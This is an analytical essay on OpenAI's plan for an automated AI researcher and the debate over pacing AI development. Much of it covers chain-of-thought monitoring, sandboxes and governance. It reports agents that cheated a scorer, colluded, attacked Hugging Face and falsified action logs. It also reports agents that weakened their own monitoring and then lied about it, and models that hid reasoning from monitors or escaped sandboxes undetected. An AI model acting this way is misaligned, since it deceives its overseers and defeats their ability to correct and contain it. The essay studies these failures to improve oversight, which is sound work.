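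Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior executives, then appeared to contradict this. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, because if each improvement takes more work than the last, the lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep its usual pace. DeepMind could also have sped up since October. But the October finding is better evidence than a remark in an interview, because it came with an index and a count of code changes.

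DeepMind's experience shows that a lab can hand most of its coding to AI without a measurable change in how quickly its models improve. Such a lab could have reported figures on agent-workdays and spending as impressive as OpenAI's. OpenAI and Anthropic may use agents differently, however, so DeepMind's experience does not rule out faster progress there.

OpenAI might also miss the date on purpose. It promised in September to slow or stop development if it could not make its systems safe enough. It had already paused some training of its latest models for two weeks that summer, after the Hugging Face break-in. Pachocki wrote in an essay published the same day as the promise that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. The AI Futures Project's forecast makes an exception for a substantial voluntary slowdown.

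A short or narrow restriction may not delay OpenAI much, though. On 7 August, the company confined Astra to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%. Increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total barely changed. Researchers had moved some of their experiments to models with fewer restrictions.

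## Whether such a system can be monitored and contained

Heaven asked Pachocki in March what would happen if a system that ran a whole research program did something bad. Pachocki said the system could get out of control, be hacked, or misunderstand its instructions. As safeguards, he proposed that OpenAI read the system's reasoning as it worked and keep very powerful models away from anything they could damage.

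### Pachocki's answer

As it works, a reasoning model writes notes to itself, which researchers call its chain of thought. An agent fixing a program might note that a test has failed, list the likely causes and decide which to check first. In chain-of-thought monitoring, other models read these notes and flag anything suspicious, such as a plan to fake a result, for people to investigate. Models do most of the reading because agents write more than people could keep up with. If the method works, OpenAI learns of a bad plan before the agent has carried it out. In case the monitors miss something, the agent works inside a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what it can access.

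In *An Alien Mind*, an essay from that September, Pachocki (2026) explained why the notes should be fairly honest. OpenAI trains reasoning models by rewarding good results. As long as it doesn't also reward or punish what the notes contain, a model gains nothing in training by leaving a bad plan out of them. OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's notes from users mainly to protect this arrangement, because showing them would have created pressure to make them presentable. Pachocki conceded that a bad tendency that needs no reasoning may never appear in the notes.

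The early evidence was encouraging. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) showed that GPT-4o could catch a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, cheating on coding tasks when it read o3-mini's notes. Reading the notes could work far better than watching only what the model did. The result matters for an automated AI researcher because the models overseeing it may well be weaker than it is. Pachocki co-wrote that paper and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), in which researchers from several rival labs called the method promising but warned that it let some misbehavior through.

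OpenAI was already using the method on its own staff's coding agents, and it described the system the day before Heaven's interview appeared. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a version of GPT-5.4 reviewed each agent's actions and reasoning only after a session had ended, checking for conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules and sending suspicious cases to people. Such a review can help prevent later problems, but it can't stop an agent in the middle of a bad plan. A system that works alone for weeks would need to be monitored while it runs.

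Monitoring also works better against some of Pachocki's three dangers than others. An agent that decides to cheat may write down its plan, where a monitor can find it. A misunderstood instruction is harder to detect because there is no bad plan to find, so the monitor has to infer what the person meant and compare that with what the agent is doing.

The whole answer depends on the notes reflecting the model's real reasoning, models continuing to reason in notes, and sandboxes containing them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) adds less obvious conditions: people must be able to read the notes, the monitor must catch harmful behavior in them, and the notes must reveal something that the agent's actions alone do not.

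### Whether the notes reflect the reasoning

A model's notes may not match the computation behind its answer. The best-known danger is that a model punished during training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its notes while still acting on them, so OpenAI tries to keep the notes from its graders.

OpenAI has accidentally broken this rule by grading some models' notes during training. It investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have made those models much harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organization, judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised. The rule is also getting harder to follow. Pachocki wrote that agents' reasoning increasingly blends into their messages to people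 and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.

A model might also deliberately hide things in its notes. OpenAI's March 2026 post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' poor control over their notes as a reason for confidence. Korbak (2025) had made the same point in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, saying that models had trouble leaving information out of their notes even when told to.

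That reply held up for about six months, until Pachocki in September gave models' growing skill at manipulating their own reasoning as one cause of a "progressively diminishing" ability to rely on the notes. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had called this method its primary bet and was now reporting that it worked substantially less well on GPT-6 Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

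Outside tests support Pachocki's view. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reported on 2 December that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). When AISI asked models to leave certain content out of their notes, recent models did so better than older ones. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the recent models still struggled to keep the content out when the notes ran to tens of thousands of words. That is mildly encouraging for the 2028 system, since a long research project should produce very long notes. AISI tested only models explicitly told to leave things out, and gave no figures on how often models do so in ordinary use.

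A model can also misbehave without writing anything misleading. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. It also found that the models often didn't reason about the cheating in their notes, so a monitor that only looks for suspicious reasoning would miss those cases.

A model's notes can leave out its motive even when it needs the notes to do the work. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from its reasons for giving a particular answer. For example, an agent might have to write out every step of an experiment but never mention why it chose that experiment over a better one. This omission would be serious in a system that chooses its own research directions, because a supervisor would most want to know the reasons for those choices.

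The best reply is that labs can train models to write more useful notes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that training for short reasoning can remove information that monitors need. Its method restores more of that information. On three benchmarks, it helped monitors predict models' safety-related behavior, even for models whose notes had not deteriorated. Because the method targets notes that lack information, these results are weaker evidence about a model that is trying to mislead its readers.

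### Whether models will keep writing them

Korbak gave a technical reason to expect models to keep writing notes. Language models use a design called a transformer, which can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each piece of text. On a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and build on them, much as a person needs paper for long division. The objection is that better models can do more of this work without writing it down. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), another paper that Pachocki co-wrote, had warned that monitoring might stop working as the systems kept growing.

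AISI measured the change with mathematics problems. 凤凰网科技 reported that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models had solved only problems that would take about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some of the properties were weakening faster than they had anticipated. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had drawn on 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight might erode.

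Forty minutes is short compared with a research project, and no current model could do months of work without writing any of it down. But many bad decisions take much less thought. A researcher can decide in a few seconds to drop an inconvenient result, and a model could presumably do the same without recording the decision.

The trend will also be hard for OpenAI to avoid. OpenAI's study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that the ability to reason without notes closely tracks improvements in pretraining. OpenAI's researchers had credited Codex with helping to generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents that speed up pretraining research may therefore also be helping to make their successors harder to monitor.

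A design change could have the same effect. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that Astra uses a "looped transformer", which still writes notes but can do more of its reasoning without them. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this, and no leading lab is known to have released a model that does no written reasoning. Google DeepMind has said its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, though it said the model's notes are still legible and informative.

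OpenAI disclosed Astra's substantial decline in monitorability and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman concluded that damage to a lab's reputation may not be enough to keep notes readable. They want every lab to report on the same five indicators, but would let each lab choose the best available way to measure them. One indicator is whether qualified outsiders have access to the raw notes, because nobody outside a lab can check its figures without them. Each indicator had been reported by at least one lab, but no lab had reported all five.

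Pachocki thinks the problems are "not necessarily insurmountable". He hopes OpenAI can make the notes easier to monitor, for instance by learning more about how its different training objectives interact. He also thinks it could be very valuable to combine the notes with activation monitoring, in which a detector examines the activity inside the network. In principle, this can pick up reasoning that a model never writes down. AISI judged that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

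### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them separate. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, mostly after looking for ways to cheat on these tasks, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

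The agents were working together to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognized that this was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. Of the 533 agents active on their message board during the attack, over 90% soon took part.

In this incident, the agents' notes were a more reliable guide than the records of their actions. Agents wrote openly in their notes about faking records to deceive the scorer, and they showed no interest in altering the notes. At least 20% did show interest in altering the action records, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some false entries, all on a small scale.

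But OpenAI wasn't monitoring the agents. It had focused its monitoring on staff use of its most advanced models and on those models' main training runs, which it considered riskier, and didn't monitor other work. OpenAI has since said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents, which is believable given how much they wrote about their plans. The break-in is therefore fairly good evidence for Pachocki's method, though it also suggests that OpenAI didn't apply it carefully. The containment failed, because the agents reached one another and an outside company.

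One of the agents handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of their work to other agents. Together they reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached. OpenAI wants this kind of cooperation in research, and Heaven described the 2028 system as many agents working together. But it also makes monitoring harder, because an agent's notes may describe a harmless task that serves a harmful plan elsewhere in the group.

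The inquiry focused on 7–13 July and left out earlier incidents in training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove private information from the report, but the investigators said nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of them called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. If later models carry out a similar attack, investigators may have much less readable notes to work from.

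*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, accepted that reasonable monitoring would have stopped the attack. But it objected to OpenAI describing such measures as reducing misalignment, the gap between what a model does and what people intend, because catching an agent does not change what it tries to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praised OpenAI for pausing the internal use of another model to build better safeguards, but rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer for models that keep trying to get around their restrictions.

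OpenAI also trains its models to behave better. Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI reported in September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with code that other people's programs rely on. Astra could still be better behaved on average. A disagreement like this is one reason Pachocki considers the means of checking alignment arguably more important than the training methods.

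### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

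These cases resemble the third danger on Pachocki's list, a misunderstood instruction. The false denial is harder to explain that way, and it shows why a supervisor can't rely on asking an agent what it did.

An automated AI researcher would have many innocent reasons to change its monitors, because OpenAI would want it to improve the company's software, and that includes the monitors. A person told to speed up a slow system might also switch off a logging tool, but most companies don't let employees turn off the checks on their own work. OpenAI can apply the same rule to agents by putting the monitors where the agents can't change them.

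Better monitors also help, within limits. OpenAI tested new monitors by replaying a small set of situations in which a model built for long tasks had misbehaved. The new monitors caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses minor. In one miss, the model explored colleagues' computing resources without a good reason. The test covered only problems OpenAI already knew about, so it can't establish how many unknown ones the monitors would miss.

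### Whether sandboxes hold

For its December report, AISI tested containment in simulated sandboxes. A monitor watched each model's actions but could not read its notes. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model identified only by the codename Derwent.

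The 45% figure excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of the total. It escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The test is better evidence of what such a model can do than of what the version customers use would do.

Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The compounding formula behind Downey's objection to long tasks helps explain this. If a monitor has a 30% chance of noticing each suspicious action, an agent that needs one such action will go unnoticed 70% of the time, but an agent that needs ten will go unnoticed about 3% of the time. A lab can therefore make a sandbox much safer by requiring many steps to leave it, even if the monitor is mediocre.

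Containment becomes harder as the number of agents grows. If a monitor stops 99% of attempts and 700 agents make one each, about seven will succeed. This calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. Agents that share what they learn, as they did in July, could succeed more often.

### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the July break-in, OpenAI paused all work on its research computers in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It let jobs resume as they met new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the phase of training that rewards models for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

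The same post described a new monitoring system that depends less on the notes. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which read the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, a substantial amount for a lab whose supply of chips already limits how many experiments it can run.

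Another failure occurred in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet despite new controls that OpenAI had designed to prevent unauthorized access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Later that month, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI's most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training.

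OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brought the new rules together. Models are trained without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, its work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central system can also cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is fast enough to stop almost any research project, but it doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do about it, which could take an hour under the August rules.

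OpenAI now also reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. For training runs, it has begun to introduce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, called them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those used in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new behavior emerges at each new level of ability. A safety case would be especially difficult to make for an automated AI researcher. The system would need to write training code and run experiments on the computers that the safeguards protect, so OpenAI could not rely only on denying it access.

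## Who would hold the power, and who should decide

Even if OpenAI's monitors and sandboxes worked perfectly, somebody would still decide what the automated researcher worked on. Pachocki raised this problem himself in the March interview, telling Heaven that if a data center can do the work of a large organization, a couple of people could direct work that once needed thousands. He thought governments would have to work out what to do about it.

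### What a large staff prevents

The argument depends on the fact that employees do more than their jobs. They can refuse an order, resign, or tell a reporter what is going on. Suppose that n people work on a harmful project and each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. Then:

P(somebody exposes the project) = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is over 99% with 1,000 people and about 2.5% with five. This formula overstates the chance in large organizations, because employees take their cue from one another and may all stay silent. But a project run by five people and a data center has almost nobody who could object.

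The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both expressed concern about the power of AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January that AI companies were "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. These companies control large data centers, know best how to use their models, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. In August Altman worried publicly about powerful companies dominating the development of AI, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

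Cheaper research could also spread power. OpenAI's October results in mathematics cost roughly $100 to $1,000 each in computing, which a small university department can afford. In an OpenAI memo of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". Competition can stop one company from dominating the others, but it does less about the problem Pachocki raised, because a handful of people could direct the work of thousands at each competing company.

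Customers also get only the models that a company chooses to release. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, relayed a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. Withholding such a model may be the responsible choice, but it can also concentrate power, because only the company's own staff can then use it.

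### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Heaven challenged Pachocki's faith in governments, suggesting that they may be part of the problem, and cited Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a threat to national security.

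The courts have since split. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

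That argument bears on Pachocki's worry, because when AI replaces the analysts who might have refused an order, much of the remaining power to refuse belongs to whoever trains the model. A company could use that power to obstruct an elected government, but giving it up would leave the government with an AI workforce that may never object.

Heaven asked whether Pachocki really trusted other people to sort this out. Pachocki replied that he felt personal responsibility, but that OpenAI could not resolve the matter alone and policymakers would have to be heavily involved. The Pentagon dispute does not refute him, because policymakers include legislators as well as generals, but it means that new laws would have to bind the government when it uses such systems, as well as the companies that build them.

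### Whether a company should set such a goal

A blunter complaint about Pachocki's reply is that a company should not set a goal with such large consequences and leave other people to deal with them. Companies often launch products before anyone knows their full effects, but OpenAI's case is unusual because its own chief scientist wrote in September that he feared "no one is prepared for the consequences" if AI keeps improving so quickly.

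OpenAI defended announcing the goal by saying that openness served the public interest, given the system's potential impact. Secrecy would have been worse. The announcement gave governments about 29 months' notice, of which 13 had passed by the end of November 2026. But OpenAI had already made the decision, and people outside the company had no vote on it.

OpenAI also says that the technology needs democratic governance. That answer is more convincing if the company will accept rules that could delay its own plan, and Pachocki's September essay suggests that he would accept them.

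OpenAI also argues that an automated researcher could help with alignment, the work of getting AI to do what people intend. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and that he doubts researchers will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He added that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics if it focused on that, but that automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement are more urgent. As evidence, he wrote that useful safety methods have tended to arrive alongside general progress. For instance, chain-of-thought monitoring only became possible once there were reasoning models.

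The weakness here is that, although a computer can verify a proof from an untrustworthy system, nobody has a comparable test for a claim that the next model will behave well in new situations. OpenAI would be relying on a system's research to establish whether it could trust similar systems. The company acknowledged in September, Kahn reported, that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

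Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. But he stressed that he did not think greatly accelerating the field was "the right collective action", especially in the short term.

### The July letter

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had called this predicament by its standard name, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two labs score the possible outcomes out of ten. If both race, each gets 3, and if both slow down, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. Each lab scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 3 instead of 6. An agreement that each lab can check and enforce removes the incentive to race.

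On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for the means to make such an agreement. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures at the first count, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later reported 1,324. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Pachocki, Amodei and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist.

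The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing "automated AI development". According to a passage quoted by Reece (2026), society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so a person could sign while opposing any slowdown that year.

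The letter is one of the responses most closely related to OpenAI's goal, because it is specifically about automated AI development and some of its signers do work that an automated researcher would take over. However, they signed as experts on the danger, and in the quoted passages they ask for nothing on behalf of workers.

OpenAI backed the letter. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the company wrote that at "some point in the future" AI might accelerate model development so much that the world would need to pace it. It also offered to contribute to work led by the US government.

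### Pachocki's case for slowing down

Less than six weeks later, Pachocki saw the need as more immediate. In *An Alien Mind* he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He asked labs to slow down voluntarily until there were shared safety standards that a lab must meet before continuing development. He wanted these standards to grow out of the labs' existing voluntary policies and become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He also called on governments to make international coordination a top priority.

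In the same essay, Pachocki still lists building an automated researcher as part of OpenAI's first priority, along with using it to help with alignment work and keeping people involved in the process of improvement. He also wrote that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need for defenses against other AI. Kahn called this circular because the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI.

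The argument is circular only if all the labs can slow down together. If a rival will build dangerous systems anyway, a lab has a good reason to build defenses. If all the labs slow down, the need for new defenses also grows more slowly. Pachocki's two positions are consistent as a plan for the period before the labs reach an agreement, but they also give OpenAI a reason to keep going until there is one.

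### What each side proposed in the autumn

Six days after Pachocki went public, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the labs with employee-like access, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls. Altman agreed within hours. On 29 September, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

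On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, tests and audits, and the evaluators he had already proposed. It would also set speed limits to stop labs from reaching full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of the most advanced models. One speed limit would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Amodei also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases.

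Altman and Brockman published their memo the same day. They proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before each further step. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, opposed Amodei's plan. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thought the plan did not go far enough (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

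| Position | What should happen | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Develop the tools for a slowdown | Left open |
| Pachocki | Voluntary slowdowns, then mandatory safety standards | Auditors, government agencies or international bodies |
| Amodei | Outside checks, and a 60- to 90-day wait between a model and its use on the next | The US government, under a new law |
| Altman and Brockman | Limits on AI's abilities relative to people's, with safeguards before each step up | The labs, through an agreement |
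| Sacks | Labs slow down on their own if they think it necessary | Courts, through product liability |
| Lifland | Pause AI research and development, then negotiate a long international slowdown | Governments, including China's |

Amodei's waiting period would require only tracking time and a rule about which models count. OpenAI's founders would set a limit relative to human ability, which is harder to measure because a model can be far ahead of people at one task and behind them at another. The memo refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as a standard. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) dismissed the principles as an elaborate way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fairer to the first principle, since an evolving limit restrains nobody until someone sets its value, but too harsh on the second, which would stop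 a lab that could not prove its safeguards were sufficient. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) described the plan as one for the labs to agree on.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks first responded in September by asking why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). They don't, as OpenAI's pauses that summer and Anthropic's later six-week delay show, so the question is a good test of the companies' sincerity. But it doesn't solve the coordination problem. A lab that slows down alone risks falling behind rivals that don't, which is the worst outcome for it in the prisoner's dilemma, and rivals that agree to hold back products may run into antitrust law.

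Sacks wanted product liability instead of an approval system, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under product liability, companies pay for the harm their products do. The European Union's strict liability rules were due to start on 9 December. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without requiring officials to judge its research. But it fits an automated researcher badly, because OpenAI could use one for years without selling it. Courts also act after the harm, which is too late for a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

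In November Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large labs could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The economic argument is sound, because a $10 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but all the revenue of one that takes in $10 million.

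How far Sacks's objection applies depends on which models the law covers. Amodei presented his plan as legislation for frontier AI, and a rule limited to the strongest models would spare a company that adapts a small one. But VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones users can download and modify. A law broad enough to satisfy those advocates would be more open to Sacks's objection.

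The waiting period would also burden the leading company. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for each of its models that "advances the frontier". If a law used the same trigger, the leader would have to wait while companies behind it kept working. That would be a poor way for a leading lab to protect itself from competition, although costly audits could still protect it from start-ups.

Sacks has also questioned motives. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), he suggested that the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had helped set off the calls for reform, was "orchestrated". Even if he were right, legislators would still need to judge whether the proposed rules were good.

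Some people who want stricter regulation share Sacks's suspicion of the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump foolish to say that no regulation was necessary, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the solution. Karpf and Noah conclude from the companies' self-interest that the public should take over the job of regulating them, whereas Sacks cites it to argue for fewer rules.

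### Whether the delays are long enough

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that slowing to 85 would have been a closer comparison. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. The voluntary waits, at 14 days each, would then add 84 days, and the waits Amodei wants the law to require would add 360 to 540 days.

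Even those totals hold only if a lab makes no progress while it waits. A lab barred from using its newest model could continue with older ones, much as OpenAI's researchers switched to other models when the company restricted Astra in August.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called Anthropic's own delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a fair measure of how far the delay might set Anthropic back against its competitors, but a poor measure of the safety gained. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

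Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how hard the problem is. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so he wants it to pause first, to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as the competition allowed. He does not expect labs to learn how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI helping on the research, which directly challenges OpenAI's hope for its automated researcher.

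### Congress and the public

By early December the campaign for a slowdown had produced no new US laws. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, wrote that Amodei's ideas had received a chilly reception outside Anthropic. This was truer of Washington than of the industry, since other labs' leaders called for limits on the same day. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that lawmakers and the White House had been losing patience with AI executives since at least October.

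One dispute in Congress is over state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan draft in June from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden these laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI. Amodei instead wants a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further in most areas.

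Any bill also has to get past President Trump, who has rejected slowing down. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw the veto threat as an opportunity for light regulation and warned against the heavier rules that some new members favor. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses, so a law as strong as Amodei's would need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

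Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has declared a national emergency over AI and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A pause would probably stop OpenAI's plan, but a ban on superintelligence might not. Pachocki does not expect the 2028 system to match people in every way, and OpenAI could argue that a specialized researcher is not superintelligent.

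Newsweek also cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But the best-known proposals for guardrails come from those leaders.

International efforts have moved slightly further than legislation. The White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to ensure that people always control AI. Neither step limits how quickly a company can automate its research.

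For now, that decision belongs to the companies. OpenAI answers to its nonprofit foundation, whose board Paul Christiano joined in September. Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it met the challenge. Bug.hr wrote that the appointment could be a sincere attempt to deal with the danger or a way to calm critics. Christiano will keep advising the US government on AI, but not on decisions about OpenAI.
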